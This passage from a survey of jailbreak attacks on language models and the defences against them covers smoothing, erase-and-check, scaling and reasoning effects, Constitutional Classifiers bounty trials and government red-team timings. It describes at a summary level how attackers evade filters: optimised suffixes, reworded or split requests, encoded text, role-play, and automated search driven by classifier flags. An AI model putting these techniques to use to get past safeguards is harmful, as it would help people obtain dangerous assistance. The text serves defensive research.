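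The proof works because a small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies. The old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the vote can change only a little. Cohen and colleagues also show that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee has a small, adjustable chance of being wrong.

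On ImageNet, the method certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against changes of length 0.5 and 12% against changes of length 3. These limits are small, since changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 4/255, the limit RobustBench uses for ImageNet, gives a length of about 6.1. The noise also reduces accuracy on unchanged pictures, to 67% for the classifier used at length 0.5 and 44% for the one used at length 3.

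### Smoothing for text

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *SmoothLLM*. They found that optimised suffixes often stop working when a few characters change, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes characters in each, and combines the model's responses by majority vote. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) lists insertions and swaps among the possible changes.

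If a suffix still works on 20% of the altered copies, the chance that it works on most of 11 copies is only about 1%. But if a readable jailbreak still works on 60% of copies, voting raises its chance of success to about 75%. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that the changes usually break.

Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted GCG, PAIR, random search and adaptive versions of GCG, with a small but noticeable loss of ordinary performance. Cohen and colleagues' formula does not apply to SmoothLLM, because the formula is for Gaussian noise added to numbers and SmoothLLM changes characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead uses transformations that preserve a prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than other defences.

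### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, a method by Kumar and colleagues, provides a certificate for text. It runs a safety filter, which classifies prompts as harmful or safe, on the whole prompt and on each version made by deleting tokens one at a time from the end, up to a maximum of d. If the filter classifies any of these as harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

Take a harmless case in which an assistant has to keep a birthday party secret, and the filter flags questions about it. An attacker adds three nonsense words that fool the filter. Counting each word as one token, the method checks:

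| Words erased | Text the filter reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the party lamp seven green | Missed |
| 1 | Where is the party lamp seven | Missed |
| 2 | Where is the party lamp | Missed |
| 3 | Where is the party | Flagged |

Erase-and-check will reach the original request as long as the attacker's suffix has no more than d tokens, whatever those tokens are. So if the filter flags a harmful request on its own, erase-and-check also flags it with any suffix of up to d tokens. Its detection rate under these attacks can't be lower than the filter's rate on the plain requests, which researchers can measure without running an attack.

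A majority vote would have let this prompt through, because the filter flagged only one version in four. Attackers gain nothing by making a harmless request look harmful, so Kumar and colleagues only need to stop harmful requests from passing as safe, and they can reject a prompt on a single flag. They show that majority voting over the shortened versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

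Covering suffixes of 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one more for each extra token. The number grows much faster if the attacker can insert a block of tokens anywhere, or scatter single tokens through the request. For an input of 40 tokens, including the attacker's, the number of versions to check is:

| Attacker's tokens covered | Suffix | One block anywhere | Scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 191 | 760,099 |
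| 10 | 11 | 356 | about 1.2 billion |
| 20 | 21 | 611 | about 619 billion |

With a small, fast classifier as the filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a safe prompt 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, 21 checks would reject about 2% of safe prompts and 611 would reject about 46%. Real checks aren't independent, and training the classifier on shortened safe prompts reduced the false alarms. After that training, about 98% of safe prompts passed all the checks, even when the checks allowed for a block of up to 30 tokens.

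### What the certificate covers

With Llama 2 as the filter, erase-and-check certifiably detects 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the trained classifier, it detects all 120 in a test set. Used alone, the same classifier missed every harmful request when attacked with 20-token GCG suffixes. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions of each prompt caught more than 90% of those attacks, though this faster method has no certificate.

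The percentages probably overstate how well the filter works. Its developers trained it on 400 other requests from AdvBench, which contains near-duplicates, and used ChatGPT to write the safe prompts, on topics such as Halloween traditions and solar energy. Telling such prompts from harmful requests is much easier than judging borderline ones, and the certificate can't be better than the filter's judgement.

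The certificate also covers only text that an attacker adds to a request, up to the length the method allows for, and not changes to the request itself. Schwinn and colleagues exploited this within weeks by replacing the incriminating words in a request with vague ones, then using GCG to find a suffix that made the model give the harmful answer anyway. The filter flagged neither the vague request nor the suffix, so the attack succeeded without violating the guarantee.

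This was a single example, and the attack became difficult when they removed the request altogether. But people and attacks such as PAIR also reword requests when they write jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending certificates to cover changes to the request. This is harder than certifying images, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless.

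## Evidence from larger models and deployed systems

Most suffix experiments attacked small open models. Commercial chatbots are much larger, many reason at length before they reply, and their developers often add filters that outsiders can't inspect. The evidence on such systems comes from experiments that vary a model's size or reasoning time, and from attempted attacks on real products.

### Model size

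Tan and colleagues also ran GCG on a much larger model than the two small models they used to compare scoring methods. The table shows the success rates, as judged by GPT-4o, on AdvBench and on a set of harmful-code requests written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Success on AdvBench | Success on code requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
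| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Meta | about 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, probably because their loss is harder to minimise. But the models come from three companies, which used different training data and safety training. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the two smaller models don't, which could also explain part of the gap.

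The search was also short, testing 100 candidates in each of 200 steps. That is 20,000 in total, about 8% of the 256,000 in the original attack. A short search can break an easy model but fail on a harder one that a longer search would break. The 4.0% success rate therefore shows that GPT-OSS-20B is harder to attack with a small search budget, but not how well it would resist a full search. The attack succeeded more often on code requests, so the result also depends on the subject. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model checking its own reasoning has more trouble detecting harmful intent in code.

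Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models of different sizes within the same family, which removes many of these differences. They used ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, all trained on the same public text. They fine-tuned each one as a classifier for six tasks, such as detecting spam, and used GCG to find a separate ten-token suffix for each input. They didn't need a judge model, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong.

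Larger Pythia models were often, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a word-length task, size made no clear difference. Results were similarly mixed for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

None of these classifiers had safety training. When the team attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had learned to refuse harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. Without a suffix, the smallest chat model refused only about 56% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the largest. The team counted only the requests that a model had refused without a suffix. They suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

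Their experiments with adversarial training support this. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool. Five rounds cut GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but they needed more computation in total because each round took much more.

Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against suffixes on the spam task, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the adversarial string 90% of the way through the text, while smaller models improved much less. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

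Howe and colleagues then tested whether attackers or defenders gain when both use more computation. For each model size, they measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. On a log-log plot of attacker computation against adversarial training computation, the slope was below 1 at every size, so attackers gain when both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training computation would force the attacker to use only 41% more.

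The larger the model, the more computation the attacker needed for a given amount of defence. If that trend continued, attacking a very large model could take more computation than defending it. This extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights and from one kind of defence. It also assumes that attackers don't find a better algorithm, though several have appeared since GCG.

### Longer reasoning

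Developers can also let a reasoning model spend more computation on each reply by writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks they used.

Most of the tests had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve a sum and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model output 42. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

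One of the attacks used gradients to optimise embeddings directly, which an attacker with access to the model's weights could do. With no limit on their length, the optimised embeddings succeeded nearly every time, and some grew to more than 1,000 times the length of a real token's embedding. Longer reasoning helped the model resist embeddings of ordinary length on almost all tasks, but attacks that used enough of these embeddings still often worked.

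Longer reasoning gave much less protection against requests for harmful help. It helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, but when another language model rewrote each request, using feedback from up to 25 attempts, the attack soon succeeded however long the target had reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to how the attacks were scored. The rewriting often removed any sign of bad intent, so answering may no longer have broken the model's rules, but the judge still compared the answer with the original request. This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but it is less reassuring about misuse, since a person who wants the information may not care whether the model broke a rule.

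The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per successful prompt roughly doubled from the lowest level (11.0) to the highest (22.6), and was almost the same at the three middle levels (15.6 to 16.8). These averages are based on 20 successful prompts per level. When the researchers tried each level's successful prompts on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

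*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer, as long as attackers can't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning is not always enough, because some models use tools while they reason, and attackers may be able to extract the hidden text.

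*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the benefit of extra reasoning also fades against stronger attacks. Its experiments used a model that combines an image network with GPT-OSS-20B. Extra reasoning barely helped this model resist adversarial images until the researchers adversarially trained its image network, after which it helped considerably. They propose that reasoning helps only when the attacked input resembles something the model learned to handle in training. If so, longer reasoning can supplement other defences but not replace them.

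### How companies responded in 2023

The GCG team's attack on commercial chatbots was unplanned. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the researchers were discussing their results on Meta's open model. The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) reports that the researchers were surprised to get past the safeguards of closed systems too. Matt Fredrikson, a member of the team, concluded that people could attack even a huge private model by studying small open ones. Later transfer tests mostly failed outside the source model's family, which suggests that his conclusion was too general.

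*AI chatbots can fall for prompt injection attacks, leaving you vulnerable* reports the companies' replies, but it is a weak source because it is an unsigned online copy of a press article. According to the article, OpenAI blocked the published strings in ChatGPT and said it was working to make its models more resilient. Google said it trained its models to recognise bad prompts, and Anthropic said it had teams working on the problem. A Meta spokesman replied that the kind of information in question was already easy to find on the internet.

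Blocking particular strings stops people from copying them, but anyone can still run GCG again to make new ones. It also makes the defence hard to assess from outside, because if a published suffix stops working on ChatGPT, a tester can't tell whether the model has learned to resist suffixes or a filter is blocking that particular string.

Meta's reply was reasonable for many of the requests in AdvBench, but it has become weaker as models have improved. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared non-experts who used leading models with others who used only the internet. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for a virology task.

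### Filters that read the reply

Anthropic has published more than most companies about its filters and how people attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two language models as classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for the chatbot's reply. The system is meant to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

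The developers first write a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. Another language model uses the list to generate example prompts and replies. The developers then translate and reword these examples, add known kinds of jailbreak, and train the classifiers on the result. The reply classifier updates its score after every token and can stop the chatbot mid-answer.

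Filtering the reply should help against optimised suffixes. GCG lowers the chatbot's loss, but any harmful answer the chatbot gives still has to pass a separate classifier that never sees the suffix. Sharma and colleagues list GCG among the attacks that this classifier counters. An attacker would have to make the chatbot give a harmful answer that looks harmless to the classifier.

To test an early version, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part over two months, spending an estimated total of at least 3,000 hours. They submitted 113 relevant reports. None described a method that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of answers from a model without safeguards. Nine described methods that got more than six answers at that level.

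This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes the result less impressive. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading instead of the filters. Some reworded a question until it looked harmless, and others drew out replies so long that they matched many of the expected points. As in OpenAI's reasoning tests, it was hard to draw the line between ordinary information and harmful help.

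Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, criticised Anthropic for counting only universal jailbreaks, arguing that a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic explained that a novice needs reliable answers at every stage of a complicated process. This reasoning makes sense for building a weapon, but one good answer could be enough for many other kinds of misuse.

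Compared with the chatbot alone, a second version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic and used 23.7% more computation. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. This test was easier than the bounty programme because it did not include people adapting their attacks to this version.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public trial in February 2025 in which 339 participants tried to make a guarded chatbot answer eight questions about chemical weapons. They spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods used encoded text, role-play, harmless words in place of incriminating ones, and prompt injection.

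The trial made attacks easier in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly set them off. But a real attacker could spend months on the problem or pay a skilled person to do it.

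### Comparing the newer filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found ways around the two separate classifiers. Attackers could spread a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or get the chatbot to reply in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. These methods also made the chatbot less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive a worse answer, though the size of the loss varied a lot between attacks.

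Anthropic responded with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, then reduced the computation it needed in two stages. In the final version, a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations, checks every exchange while the chatbot writes. It passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

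The table compares these systems in trials with paid attackers. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The computation figures cover only the filters.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
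| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The drop in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on very few jailbreaks. If the final system were as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but they would still produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes between some of the trials.

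Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme found one with automated tools and a lot of effort. Trials like these therefore measure how much work a jailbreak takes rather than whether one exists.

### The time it takes to find a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute therefore compares systems by how long its experts took to find one.

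In two tests of protection against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, the time experts needed to break the system rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. They broke the first system with a publicly known method but had to invent a new one for the second. The roughly 40-fold increase in time is far larger than the doubling that longer reasoning achieved in OpenAI's human trial, although the tasks and methods were different. The institute attributes the increase to additional layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

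These times are for skilled attackers with experience of many systems, and the institute expects a novice to need much longer. They also measure only the time to the first success. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it within minutes until the company blocks it. A short test of the chatbot could also miss any defences that take effect later, such as closing suspicious accounts.

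Progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the same system was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Companies have concentrated their strongest filters on a few dangerous subjects, so a result for biological weapons is weak evidence about fraud or harassment.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The institute compared models' science test scores with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into their safeguards. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that increasing model size without safety training does not reliably improve robustness. However, the contest data can't separate a model's own resistance from other differences between companies.

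### Suffixes compared with prompts written by people

Anthropic's lists of the methods people used in its trials do not include optimised suffixes. Participants mostly used role-play, encoded text, step-by-step conversations and prompts that broke a task into innocent parts, and some used other language models to help. The lists cover only common or successful methods, so a few people may have tried suffixes without success.

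Attackers have good reason to prefer ordinary language. Adversarial strings optimized on open models rarely transfer to leading commercial chatbots, while a person rewriting a prompt can see the response immediately and adjust.

Attackers who have a model's weights also have little need for suffixes, since they can remove the refusals directly and, as the AI Security Institute notes, switch off any separate filters. GCG therefore seems more useful for research, such as testing how a model fails or generating attacks to train against, than for misusing a chatbot in practice. However, the trials show only which methods people chose, not what a gradient search would find with access to the private weights.

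Automated search can find jailbreaks without gradients. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. The researchers report that it produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and they believe it is the first fully automated attack to do so. It also got past the classifier that screens prompts to GPT-5, without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

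This weakens the case that private weights and hidden scores protect a filter from optimisation. But a search that learns from flags is likely to set off the classifier many times, which could let a company notice the attack. Anthropic has suggested monitoring for this pattern. How well that would work depends on how many accounts an attacker uses and how quickly the company reacts. An outside test of the classifier alone can't measure either.
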